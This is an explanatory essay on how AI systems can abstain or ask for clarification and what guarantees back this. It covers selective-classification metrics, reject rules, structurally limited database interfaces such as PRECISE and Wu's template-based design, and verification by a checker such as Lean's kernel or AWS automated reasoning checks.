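# Can an AI system mark the limits of its own reliability? Abstention, clarification and the guarantees behind them

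## What it means for a system to mark the limits of its reliability

An AI system abstains when it explicitly declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or "I cannot answer that". *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) counts two papers by Chow, from 1957 and 1970, among the earliest studies of classifiers that may reject an input instead of labelling it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have made the subject more pressing because they can produce a fluent reply to almost any request, whether or not they can answer it correctly.

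*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether language models abstain when they should, gives the example of a dog's owner who asks how much prednisone to give her dog. The prescription is for 5 mg per kilogram, but the owner doesn't mention the dog's weight. A system could guess, for instance, that the dog weighs 10 kg and reply "50 mg", which is a third of the prescribed amount if the dog weighs 30 kg. It could also decline to answer, or ask what the dog weighs. Asking the user for missing information needed to answer a request is called clarification. *AbstentionBench* counts clarifying questions as a form of abstention, along with caveats and partial answers. The distinction is still worth keeping because a system that asks, unlike one that only declines, may end up giving the right dose.

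### Four reasons for not answering

The dose question is underspecified. It has a right answer, but the owner left out a fact that they could supply in one line. Sometimes a question could instead mean two different things, and only the user can tell which one they meant.

Other questions have no known answer. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of abstention in language models by Wen, Yao and colleagues, gives the example of what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050. Adding context does not make such questions answerable, and Kirichenko and colleagues use this to distinguish them from underspecified questions, which become answerable when the user supplies the missing context.

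A system may also be unable to answer a request that someone else could. For example, a text-only assistant cannot draw a picture, and a model may have seen too little about an obscure person to know their occupation. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) instructs an automatic judge of abstention to use separate labels for unanswerable questions, underspecified requests and unsupported requests, which involve a kind of input or output the system cannot handle. The unanswerable label, though, covers both facts that the model happens not to know and facts that nobody knows. That is a little unfortunate, because a better model would help only with facts that somebody knows.

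Finally, a request can fall outside the scope the system's builders declared in advance. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) describes a sales-reporting system that answered questions matching one of a few thousand written templates and turned away the rest, including some it could in principle have answered. A user who hits this limit should pick another question from the list, whereas someone who forgot to mention the dog's weight needs to supply it. A bare "I can't answer that" doesn't tell users which of these to do.

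Wen and colleagues express the decision to answer or abstain as a formula. One function, a(x), scores how answerable a request x is, and another, c(x, y), scores the model's confidence in a candidate answer y. A third scores agreement with human values, but refusing a request as harmful is a judgement about what a system ought to say, not about whether it would be right. If any score is zero, the system abstains completely. For intermediate scores, the outcome depends on a combining function that the designer chooses. Because the formula leaves that function open, it works better as a way of sorting methods than as a method. For example, it separates methods that need only the request, as a(x) does, from those that need an answer to already exist, as c(x, y) does. Wen and colleagues say that most existing methods rely on confidence, and that it is hard to express in terms of confidence whether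 a question has an answer at all.

### The failure region and its outer bound

Let f(x) be the answer a system would give to input x if it had to give one. The failure region is the set of inputs for which f(x) is wrong. This region depends on the system, so retraining the model changes it. Questions with no answer are in every system's failure region, because any definite reply to them is wrong. Most underspecified questions are in it too, except those the system answers correctly by luck.

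An outer bound is a declared set that contains the whole failure region and may also contain inputs the system would get right. A system that abstains on everything in the outer bound never gives a wrong answer, even if the bound is larger than necessary, so nobody has to know the exact shape of the failure region. For example, if all of a pharmacy assistant's errors concern animals, its builders can declare animals out of bounds without finding out which animal questions it gets wrong. The assistant will then also abstain on the animal questions it would have got right.

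The set of all inputs is always a valid outer bound on a system's failures, and a system that abstains on everything is never wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener likewise note that a classifier can trivially reach zero error by rejecting every input, and they ask what share of inputs it can be guaranteed to accept while still making no errors. A promise that a system's failures stay inside a declared region is therefore worth very little until someone states how much lies outside that region.

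### Measuring what a system answers and how often it is wrong

Coverage is the share of inputs that a system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among the answers it gives. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's notation, a selection function g(x) gives the probability that the system answers x. Coverage is the average of g, and selective risk is the average of loss times g, divided by coverage. Joint risk omits the division and is the probability, over all inputs, that the system both answers and is wrong.

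Many systems attach a confidence score to each answer and release the answer only if the score reaches a threshold. The table lists ten hypothetical answers from highest to lowest confidence. Each row shows what happens if the system releases that answer and all those above it.

| Rank | Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
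| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.93 | wrong | 40% | 25.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.90 | right | 50% | 20.0% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.86 | right | 60% | 16.7% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.82 | right | 70% | 14.3% | 10% |
| 8 | 0.71 | wrong | 80% | 25.0% | 20% |
| 9 | 0.64 | right | 90% | 22.2% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 30.0% | 30% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Risk does not always fall steadily as the system answers fewer requests. Here it is 30% at full coverage and 14.3% when the system answers seven requests, but 25% when it answers only four, because one of the wrong answers has a confidence of 0.93. A perfect ranking would put the seven right answers first, and the system could then answer 70% of requests without error. With this ranking, it can answer only 30% without error. The model's answers are the same in both cases,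 so the 40-point difference in coverage is due entirely to the confidence score.

Someone who has just received an answer needs the selective risk, and an operator who counts wrong answers per thousand requests needs the joint risk. Joint risk is easier to make look good, because a system can lower it just by answering fewer requests. A system that answers one request in a hundred, and gets every one of those wrong, has a joint risk of 1% and a selective risk of 100%.

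For comparing whole systems across all thresholds, however, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues for joint risk, which it calls generalized risk. The usual summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve, roughly the average of the selective-risk column, which gives confident errors disproportionate weight. Moving the wrong answer in the table from rank 4 to rank 1 raises its contribution to that average from 0.11 to 0.29, but raises its contribution to the average joint risk only from 0.07 to 0.10. In the paper's comparison of 13 confidence scores on six data sets, switching from this area to joint risk substantially changed the rankings on five of them. A hospital may want confident errors to count for more, but it should then choose the weight itself rather than use the one built into the average.

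Benchmarks add a complication because they label questions, while the failure region depends on the system. One measure collected by Wen and colleagues, abstention precision, is the share of a system's abstentions that fall on questions labelled as ones to abstain on. Abstaining on an answerable question therefore counts as a mistake even if the system would have got it wrong. Abstention recall, however, counts wrong answers to answerable questions as missed chances to abstain. So a system that abstains on an answerable question it would have got wrong lowers its precision but raises its recall. Each figure is hard to interpret without the other and the coverage.

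"Coverage" has a second meaning in conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that output a set of candidate answers. Prediction-set coverage is the probability that this set contains the right answer. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that this probability is at least 1 − α, where α is an error level the user picks. High coverage alone doesn't make a set useful, since a set listing every possible answer has 100% coverage. The guarantee is also marginal, meaning that it holds on average over inputs and not for each input or group. For example, coverage could be 90% overall but 95% on nine-tenths of the inputs and 45% on the remaining tenth.

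### When abstaining is worth its cost

Chow's reject rule of 1970 sets the threshold by comparing expected losses. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and an abstention d. If the system answers, its expected loss is p, the probability that the answer is wrong. If it abstains, its loss is d. So it should answer if p is below d and abstain if p is above d; if they are equal, either choice is optimal.

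*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses d = 0.2 as an illustration, so one wrong answer counts as much as five abstentions. If a system's best answer has an 0.86 chance of being right, the expected loss is 0.14 for answering and 0.20 for abstaining, so it answers. At 0.71, the expected loss for answering rises to 0.29, so it abstains. The decision depends only on whether the probability is above or below 0.8. If the confidences in the table are taken at face value, the rule releases the first seven answers. This gives one error and three abstentions, for a total loss of 1.6, compared with 3 for answering everything and 2 for answering nothing.

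It is often hard to set a penalty for abstaining, for instance when errors and refusals do different kinds of harm. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare Chow's formulation with two that need no such penalty. One maximises coverage under a ceiling on selective risk, and the other minimises selective risk above a floor on coverage. They prove that all three lead to the same kind of strategy, in which the system chooses the answer with the lowest expected loss and abstains if that loss is above a threshold. Exactly at the threshold, it may have to randomise. In the table, an abstention penalty of 0.2, a ceiling of 15% on selective risk and a floor of 70% on coverage all select the same seven answers. The designer's main need is therefore a score that ranks inputs correctly by risk.

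The proofs assume that someone knows the true probabilities, but in practice nobody does. A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute, and Wen and colleagues cite several studies in which it was too high. From the confidences in the table, we would expect 1.68 errors in ten answers. The system made three, but ten answers are too few to show that it is overconfident.

Designers therefore choose the threshold using a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. The set has to be reasonably large because a short run of right answers can happen by chance. The first three answers in the table are right, but a system with an error rate of 20% gets three in a row right about half the time.

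Relying on the threshold for future requests requires a further assumption, usually exchangeability. This means that the order of the examples carries no information, so shuffling the calibration examples and the future ones together would not change their joint probability. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) points out that exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, even though each card changes the odds for the next.

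The assumption fails under distribution shift, when the inputs met in use differ from those used for calibration. For example, a veterinary assistant's released answers might be wrong 5% of the time about dogs and 40% of the time about reptiles. If reptiles make up 5% of the answered questions in the calibration set, the selective risk there is 6.75%. If a reptile clinic then adopts the assistant and their share of answered questions rises to 40%, the selective risk rises to 19%, even though the model and threshold haven't changed.

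### Two ways of declining

Wu names two ways to build abstention into a system. In statistical abstention, the system produces a candidate answer but withholds it when its estimated reliability falls below a threshold. This method depends on future requests resembling the calibration set. In structural abstention, the part of the system that computes answers has no representation of the request, so there is no candidate to score. This method depends on people having specified the answerable questions correctly, and Wu concedes that a badly written template produces wrong answers without warning.

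## The case for making unanswerable requests impossible to express

Structural abstention is older than large language models. The idea comes from research on letting people query databases in English.

### Questions a database can answer without guessing

Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz (2003), in *Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, hold that an interface may fail to understand its users but should almost never misunderstand them. They compare a misunderstanding to a mouse that usually responds to a click but sometimes sends the user to a random place. Their program, PRECISE, translates English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. It answers only questions they call semantically tractable and asks the user to rephrase the rest.

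The definition relies on a lexicon, which lists the words that can refer to each table, column and entry in the database. PRECISE builds the lexicon from the names in the database and a general dictionary of synonyms. A question is semantically tractable if it contains a question word such as "what" and its words have at least one valid match to the database. In a valid match, every word is accounted for, and each meaningful word or phrase matches a different database element. A word for a column must pair with an entry in that column, and a word for a table must pair with something in that table. The paired words must also be linked grammatically, as determined by a separate program called a parser.

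In the question "What are the HP jobs on a Unix system?", "HP" could be a company or a computing platform. The lexicon lists "system" as a word for the platform column, so "system" has to pair with a platform, and a match can use each column only once. If "HP" were the platform, "Unix" would have nothing left to match, so "HP" must be the company. PRECISE finds such matches with a maximum-flow algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, and doesn't need to estimate which reading is more likely.

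When two valid matches lead to different queries, PRECISE asks the user which they meant. In "What are the systems analyst jobs in Austin?", for example, the job title could be "systems analyst", or "analyst" in the area "systems". If there is no valid match, PRECISE declines. It couldn't handle "What are some of the neighborhoods of Chicago?" because "neighborhood" was not in its lexicon. Two rival interfaces ignored the parts of a question they couldn't parse and answered the rest. That is risky because a single word can change the meaning, and an interface that skipped "vegan" in "vegan restaurants downtown" might recommend a steakhouse.

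Popescu and colleagues prove that, for a given lexicon and parser, PRECISE is sound (it returns only valid matches) and complete (it returns all of them) on semantically tractable questions. Completeness matters because a program that stopped at the first valid match could not detect that a question was ambiguous.

They tested PRECISE on three databases, with several hundred questions for each that another research group had collected. Semantically tractable questions made up 97% of the restaurant set, 88% of the jobs set and 77.5% of the geography set. For every question it answered, PRECISE produced a query that agreed with the one an expert had written by hand. Semantic tractability therefore sets a stated limit on what PRECISE will answer, and between 3% and 22.5% of the questions in each set fell outside it.

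A further test used 70 new questions per database from graduate students. Precision, the share of answers that were right, fell by 5.6% on average for a rival interface that had learned from examples, while PRECISE still made no mistakes. This is good evidence for the structural approach, although it comes from only three databases, each on a single topic. PRECISE's matching rules don't depend on how often people ask each kind of question, so a new mix can lower its coverage but shouldn't cause errors as long as the lexicon and parser also handle the new questions correctly.

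### What the theorem takes for granted

That last condition is demanding. *Modern Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Popescu, Armanasu and colleagues, 2004) describes what happens when it fails. PRECISE can accept readings it should have ruled out if the lexicon lacks a constraint, and it misinterprets the question if someone uses a word in a sense the lexicon doesn't have. For example, its lexicon treats "town" as a synonym for "city", so a user who wants only small places would get the large ones as well.

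PRECISE's accuracy depended heavily on its parser. The 2004 test used 448 questions about air travel, of which 95.8% were semantically tractable. With the original parser, trained mainly on newspaper text, the correct query was among those PRECISE returned for only 61.9% of questions. The team then retrained part of the parser on 150 hand-labelled questions and let PRECISE override parses that contradicted its lexicon, which raised the figure to 94.0%. With parses corrected by hand, it reached 95.8%, which covered every tractable question. The theorem therefore held where its assumptions were true, but using an ordinary parser lost a third of the questions. The accuracy figure counts both refusals and wrong readings as failures, so we can't tell from it how many of the lost questions would have produced misleading answers.

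In *COVER*, Minock (2017) revised the definition of semantic tractability and covered 89% of 880 geography questions, compared with 77% for PRECISE. COVER guarantees that the set of queries it returns includes the right one, under three assumptions that Minock calls strong but achievable. The user's mental picture of the data must match the database, the lexicon must not list only wrong meanings for any word or phrase, and the grammatical analysis must connect all the words in the question. The set held 7.6 readings on average, with a median of two, so the user often still has to pick one.

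Minock also tried to extend the definition to questions such as "What are the states with the most cities?" but gave up because he could not find a decidable semantics for them (rules of meaning that a program can always finish checking). In many cases, his attempts allowed wrong matches and missed the right one. He suspects that the class of tractable questions has a natural limit, though nobody has proved where it lies.

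### Keeping invention away from the answer

Wu takes a cruder approach, in which people list the answerable question types one by one. He begins his argument with a sales manager who can't read SQL. If a language model writes her query and makes a mistake, she can't tell the resulting number from a correct one. If the system is right 85% of the time but can't identify which answers are wrong, she has lost the analyst who used to check her figures and doesn't know which ones to trust.

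Wu's remedy is a rule he calls the perimeter invariant. A component that can make things up may affect which question the system answers, but never the value the system returns. Wu calls the part of the system where invention is allowed the shell, and the part where it is forbidden the kernel. Between them is a confirmation, a sentence in ordinary language that tells the user which question the system is about to answer. Wu divides the work among four roles.

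| Role | Input | Output | Obligation | Generative model allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | The user's words and the request so far | An updated request | Record what the words settle and leave the rest blank | Yes |
| Elicitor | The request so far | A message to the user | Choose what to ask next and phrase it | Yes |
| Grounder | The request so far | A complete question or an explicit failure | Decide whether the request is an answerable question, and never approximate | No |
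| Compiler | A complete question | A database query | Always produce the same query for the same question | No |

For this to work, the system has to store what is missing from a request as well as what the user has said. Wu's system used a row of ones and zeros, one for each type of information. If the types are product, place, measure, date and store, the question "How many Phone 12 did store A sell yesterday?" becomes (1, 0, 1, 1, 1), because it mentions everything except a place. A separate dictionary holds the values, such as "store A". Each template also has a row showing which types it requires, so the program can compare the two rows and list the gaps.

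The grounder must be total, meaning it returns a result for every possible request. "Failure" is one of the permitted results, so a refusal is ordinary output and no other component has to guess an answer. The check must also be decidable, meaning the program always finishes with a yes or a no. Wu argues that a generative model can't do this job because it can't signal failure in a way that the rest of the system could distinguish from an answer. This is a little too strong, since one can train a model to output a fixed refusal phrase. Even with such a model, a difference remains, because anyone can read the list of templates but there is no comparable list of the requests the model will refuse.

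Totality isn't enough by itself, because a program that always picked the closest template would also be total, and it would often answer a question that nobody had asked. The protection comes from the ban on approximating, and Wu's system seems less strict about this than his specification. It chose a template by combining the match between the rows with a measure of sentence similarity. Since similarity comes in degrees, the system could presumably match a request to a template that was close but wrong, and the user would have to catch the error at the confirmation.

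The compiler must always turn a given question into the same query. An auditor can then work out the query behind any figure from the confirmed question, without a log of the model's output. Each template records which table to use, which columns its slots correspond to and how to aggregate the figures. The database engine does the arithmetic. If the compiler produces the wrong query for a question, it will do so every time, so the error is reproducible and one correction fixes it for every user.

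### The dialogue loop

The system starts with whatever it knows about the user from their profile. It then goes through these steps for each message.

1. The interpreter adds to the stored request whatever the message settles.
2. If the request now contains a conflict, the elicitor names the conflict and waits for the user to resolve it.
3. If there is no conflict, the grounder looks for a matching template. If it finds one, the system restates the question and asks whether this is what the user meant.
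4. If the user agrees, the compiler writes the query, the database runs it, and the shell puts the result into a sentence.
5. If the grounder finds no template but the conversation is making progress, the elicitor asks for something that is missing.
6. If the conversation has stopped making progress, the system lists the nearest questions that it can answer.

In one of Wu's examples, a user types only "sales" and the system asks for more detail. The user replies "phones, premium-tier stores, Riverton". The system then asks whether they want phone sales by premium-tier store in Riverton, and runs no query until they say yes.

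Wu thinks that listing nearby questions is the most useful step, and that most systems leave it out. Without the list, users have to find out by trial and error what the system can't do. The list also shows them what to ask instead, which a bare "I can't answer that" does not.

The confirmation has to catch wrong defaults as well as misheard requests. Wu's system filled in missing details from each person's history, so "phone sales yesterday" from someone who usually asks about one city became a question about that city. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the interpreter leave gaps blank. The default does no harm if the user reads the city's name before agreeing, but a user in a hurry may not.

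### A clear request with several possible answers

Wu finds the example of overlapping store classes most instructive. A shop can be both "premium-tier" and "standard authorized". Suppose Riverton has three shops with the following invented figures.

| Shop | Premium-tier | Standard authorized | Phones sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | 1,200 |
| B | yes | yes | 900 |
| C | no | yes | 1,500 |

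A user asks for phone sales in premium-tier and standard authorized stores in Riverton. The premium-tier shops sold 2,100 phones and the standard authorized shops sold 2,400. Adding these gives 4,500, but that counts shop B twice because it belongs to both classes. Counting each shop once gives 3,600. If "and" means shops that belong to both classes, the answer is 900. All three answers are believable, and a user who received one would have no reason to suspect there were others.

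Wu's system stops before it computes any of them. The template for this question has one slot for a store class, but the request contains two classes that may overlap, so the request fails the consistency check in step 2. The system tells the user that they have mentioned two classes and suggests taking them one at a time. The user picks premium-tier stores, confirms the restated question and gets 2,100.

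Wu predicts that a generative system would have written a valid query and returned a plausible number. He did not test this, and a current language model might well ask what the user meant. The structural system has the advantage of checking every request, even one that sounds clear. But the check works only because somebody recorded that store classes overlap. Sales from two cities can be added safely, since no shop is in both, and the system can't distinguish cities from store classes without such a record.

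Wu says that the request has no correct answer, but "underspecified" would be more accurate, because the user could clarify it in a few words. Many users would probably want 3,600, a number that asking about one class at a time never produces. A user who asks about each class separately gets 2,100 and 2,400, and may then add them to get 4,500. To prevent this, the system would have to explain that the classes overlap, or its builders would have to write a template that counts each shop once.

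### Four guarantees and what they leave out

Wu makes four promises for the design:

- No generative component produced any figure that the system returns.
- Anyone can recover the query behind an answer from the confirmed question.
- The failure that remains is declining a question that was answerable in principle, and the user can see when this happens.
- Before receiving a value, the user has read the question it answers, in language that they can evaluate.

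The promise about figures depends on how the system writes its replies. Wu allows a language model to phrase them, and the model could alter a correct value from the database, for example by turning 5,100 into 51,000. His own system avoided this by putting the result into a prepared sentence. A builder who wants more natural replies would need to insert the number mechanically or check it afterwards.

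Wu states what he does not guarantee, starting with the correctness of the templates. If the template for phones sold points to the column for phones shipped, everyone who asks how many phones were sold gets a wrong number. The confirmation doesn't catch this, because the screen shows the right question and the error is in the query behind it. So the promise that the remaining failures are visible holds only if the templates are correct.

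Users may also agree to a question without reading it properly or understanding it. Wu gives the example of financial reports, where the same account can have different totals depending on the accounting basis. He thinks a confirmation that leaves out the basis is worse than none, because it reassures people about something they haven't checked.

Wu also promises nothing about coverage. A system with an empty list of templates would satisfy all four promises. The requests that match no template include all of the system's failures only if every template is right and every user confirms the question they meant to ask. Wu does not report what share of people's questions the templates cover.

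The claim that users are better off with visible refusals than with fluent errors is also untested, as Wu acknowledges. He suggests asking both kinds of system the same questions and counting how often users notice a wrong answer, but he knows of no study that has done this.

### Has the trust only moved?

Wu agrees that this approach moves trust from the model to whoever writes the templates. A critic could see no gain in that, but Wu argues that the trust is better placed because someone who knows the data can check the link between a question and its query once, before anyone relies on it. When a model writes a new query for each request, no one can check the query until the request arrives, and by then the only person present may be a sales manager who can't read SQL.

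The work is large but finite. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes per template, a list of 3,000 takes 1,000 hours, or about six months for one person. Wu reports that the first few hundred templates provide most of the coverage, because people ask a few kinds of question very often. Reviewing 300 templates would take 100 hours. He also recommends that templates use something narrower than SQL where possible, such as metrics the organisation has already defined, because this leaves fewer ways to make a mistake.

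This reply seems broadly right to me for stable data and repetitive questions, but "once" is optimistic. A review is valid only for the tables as they were at the time, so if the company later changes what counts as a sale, an approved template can become wrong without anyone editing it. A bad template also misleads everybody who uses it until somebody finds the fault, whereas a model's errors may be scattered across different requests. Whether that is worse depends on how quickly people find the fault, and if many people see a wrong figure every week, they at least have many chances to notice it.

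### Other designs that divide the work

Some systems that compute their answers by fixed rules do not satisfy the perimeter invariant. *Meet, Compare, or Abstain* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term structural abstention for its question-answering system, LatWeave, which stores facts in hierarchies, such as one for species and one for habitats. When asked for aquatic mammals, the system looks for entries that fall under both headings and finds the whale. If asked for terrestrial whales, it finds nothing and abstains. Adding conditions to a request can never turn an abstention into an answer, because extra conditions can only remove entries.

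This search uses no language model, but earlier steps use one to extract the facts from documents and to translate each question into a search plan. If the model extracts a false fact, the search will return it just as reliably as a true one. By Wu's standard, a component that can fabricate has then affected the value. Ren and colleagues reduce the risk by requiring each fact to include its supporting passage. This lets a person check the fact, but it doesn't prove that the model read the passage correctly.

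On 130 test questions, 35 of which lacked the information needed for an answer, LatWeave had an abstention accuracy of 97.1% and a leak rate (the share of unanswerable questions it answered anyway) of 2.9%. That leak rate is consistent with a single leak, but with so few unanswerable questions, a true rate of nearly 15% would also be compatible with the result. The result is encouraging, but it also shows that a structural method can still make mistakes when a model supplies the structure.

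A fixed rule can also be a bad one. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reads each source separately and reports a conclusion, a reliability category, a rationale and where the evidence came from. A fixed formula then adds up the weighted reports and returns a conclusion only if the total reaches a threshold. The system abstains because a score is too low, so this is statistical abstention in a system with separate parts.

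Wu shows that adding up votes in this way goes wrong when the number of sources varies. Suppose a conclusion is true in 20% of cases, and each source supports it 90% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. If two out of three independent sources support the conclusion, it has about a 39% chance of being true. If two out of six do, the chance is about 0.1%, because the other four sources didn't support it. Both cases have two votes, so a threshold on the number of votes treats them alike. The paper reports no risk-coverage curve, so it doesn't show how much the option to return nothing reduces the system's errors.

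### From returned values to executed actions

Wu hypothesizes that the perimeter invariant also applies to systems that act, but has not built such a system. A component that can fabricate could then influence which action the system proposes, but never which action it carries out. The kernel would turn each confirmed intention into exactly one effect and refuse unsupported requests, whereas a less constrained system might improvise something similar. Errors are more serious here than with values, because a wrong figure can be corrected later but an executed action has already happened.

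Yates, Etzioni and Weld (2003) offer an early precedent, however. In *A Reliable Natural Language Interface To Household Appliances*, they extended PRECISE to commands for a telephone with an answering machine. Their system, EXACT, represents the state of the phone as a small database and treats a command as a request to change some of its entries. A planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, then works out which of the phone's functions to use. Yates et al. state that the combined system is sound if the language interface and the planner are both sound.

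If a user says "Delete my old messages", a planner whose only goal is to remove the old messages might use the phone's function for deleting all messages. EXACT therefore adds to the goal everything that is currently true and that the user didn't ask to change. The new messages must then remain, so the planner deletes the old ones one at a time.

EXACT can also give two kinds of refusal. If a sentence has no valid match in the database, the system can reply that it didn't understand. If there is a match but the planner finds no plan, the phone can't do what the user wants, because the planner is complete, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists. A request to mute a call gets this second refusal, since the phone has no mute function. The user then knows that rephrasing won't help.

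Yates and colleagues collected 72 sentences from seven students and faculty members. They left out 11 that implied a goal without stating one, such as "It's too loud". EXACT interpreted 82% of the other 61, all correctly. Counting the 11 excluded sentences as declined would lower its coverage to 69%. The test was small and used a simulated phone, so it supports Wu's hypothesis only for a device whose manual lists everything it can do. The protection against side effects also requires a complete description of what is currently true. The researchers could write one for a phone with 37 actions and five tables, but it is hard to see who could write one for an agent that works on the open internet.

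## The case for releasing only what a checker accepts

Wu keeps generative models from computing answers, but people then have to write out the answerable questions in advance. Another design needs no such list. It lets an undecomposed model, one that both interprets the request and produces the answer, propose anything. The system releases a proposal only if a separate program, the checker, accepts it. If no proposal passes, the system abstains.

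This design doesn't fit neatly into either of Wu's categories. The abstention isn't structural, because the system has a candidate answer, and it isn't statistical, because the decision to release that answer doesn't depend on an estimate of its reliability.

### Why the guarantee doesn't depend on the generator

A checker is sound if everything it accepts meets a stated specification. Suppose a user wants two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. The checker multiplies whatever pair the model proposes. It rejects 81 and 99, which give 8,019, and accepts 83 and 97. The accepted pair is correct whether the model found it by algebra or by luck.

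A system that releases only what a checker accepts has zero joint risk, measured against the specification, for any generator and any mix of requests. It needs no calibration set and does not assume exchangeability. A worse model or a shift towards harder requests lowers coverage without causing errors.

Soundness matters most when the model makes many attempts. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is right and the system makes up to 5,000 independent attempts. With a sound checker, it has a 99.3% chance of finding a right answer and never releases a wrong one. If the checker instead lets through 1% of wrong proposals, it accepts about one right answer and ten wrong ones per 1,000 proposals, so 91% of what it accepts is wrong. A better generator would lower that figure, so the guarantee again depends on the generator.

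All of the system's failures fall among the requests for which no proposal passes the checker. Users can't look up these requests in advance, as they could read Wu's list of templates, so they discover them by asking. They also learn little about the cause of a refusal, since the claim may be false or the model may have needed more time. Designers have to set some time limit, because no program can determine for every statement whether it has a proof.

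### How a kernel checks a small theorem

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program inside it, the kernel, checks every proof. In Lean, the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even looks like this:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ m : Nat, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n : Nat, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k : Nat, a + b = 2 * k
```

The first line introduces two natural numbers, a and b. The second is the assumption that each is twice some natural number, and the third is the claim that their sum is too. The symbol ∃ means "there exists".

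A model might propose k = m + n. Then a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n) = 2k, by the distributive law. In Lean, the finished proof specifies the rule or earlier theorem behind each step. The kernel accepts the proof after checking that the proposed k is a natural number, that each rule applies where the proof uses it, and that the result is exactly the claim.

If the model proposes k = m × n, it has to justify 2m + 2n = 2mn. No justification can work, because the two sides are 4 and 2 when m and n are both 1. The kernel rejects the proof because the justification it received doesn't establish the step. It doesn't search for the counterexample. The model can then try again.

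Lean also lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or add their own axioms. A system that releases only checked proofs has to look for both, since a model could otherwise "prove" a theorem by assuming it.

### Lean proofs in recent practice

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad by searching for Lean proofs. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, so the system didn't have to translate them correctly itself.

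In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open research problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model that had found the solutions, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. Quartz reported that the published Lean proofs contained no "sorry", the placeholder Lean uses for a missing proof.

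OpenAI's larger release that October included results that the kernel had not accepted. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, which came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI published Lean versions of many proofs and warned that some of the unformalized results could contain issues. About 42% of the main results had a formalization, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, so a rule of releasing only what the kernel accepted would have held back the other 58%.

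The warning proved justified within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reported. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* lists problems with their proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. A kernel catches a wrong sign in any formalized step, but not a missing citation or a hypothesis so strong that the theorem is no longer interesting.

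Without a formal proof, checking a result is slow. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review. Formalization need not take long. Mint reports that OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid motion, took 88 hours to find and 17 to formalize and verify.

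### What Amazon's 99% measures

Amazon Web Services (AWS) applies the idea to ordinary business rules. Its Automated Reasoning checks compare a chatbot's answers with a written policy, such as an airline's refund rules. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe the process:

1. A language model translates the policy into logical rules, which people can inspect and correct.
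2. Three language models separately translate the chatbot's answer into premises and a conclusion.
3. A solver, a program that determines whether logical and arithmetical constraints can all hold at once, compares the translations. By default, all three must agree.
4. The solver checks whether the conclusion follows from the rules and the premises. If it does, the answer is "Valid".

Other verdicts cover answers that contradict the policy, answers that may or may not be true, and text that the models couldn't translate or translated inconsistently. Step 3 is a form of statistical abstention, because agreement among the models serves as a confidence score.

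In one example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot says this isn't enough. The obvious calculation gives $35.75 with tax, but the policy lets visitors buy discounted credits, which reduce the senior discount but still lower the total to just under $35.34. The solver found this option and did not approve the answer, whereas two language models with reasoning switched on wrongly approved it.

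AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses" but doesn't define accuracy. The closest figure in the paper by An and colleagues is 99.4% for soundness, which they define as one minus the probability that an answer is both wrong and approved. This definition is looser than one that requires the checker never to approve a wrong answer.

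The test used 563 question-and-answer pairs, each checked three times. The table shows some of the results as coverage and selective risk, counting each approval as an answer given. Recall is the share of valid answers that the method approved.

| Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Joint risk | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, three translations that must agree | 10.6% | 5.6% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
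| AWS, one translation | 20.4% | 7.8% | 1.6% | 28.0% |
| Three language models as judges, unanimous | 23.4% | 7.6% | 1.8% | 32.4% |

Of the 179 approvals, 10 were wrong, and the system failed to approve about 85% of the valid answers. Accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. An and colleagues chose joint risk because their customers operate chatbots, but a user who reads an approved answer faces a 5.6% risk that it is wrong.

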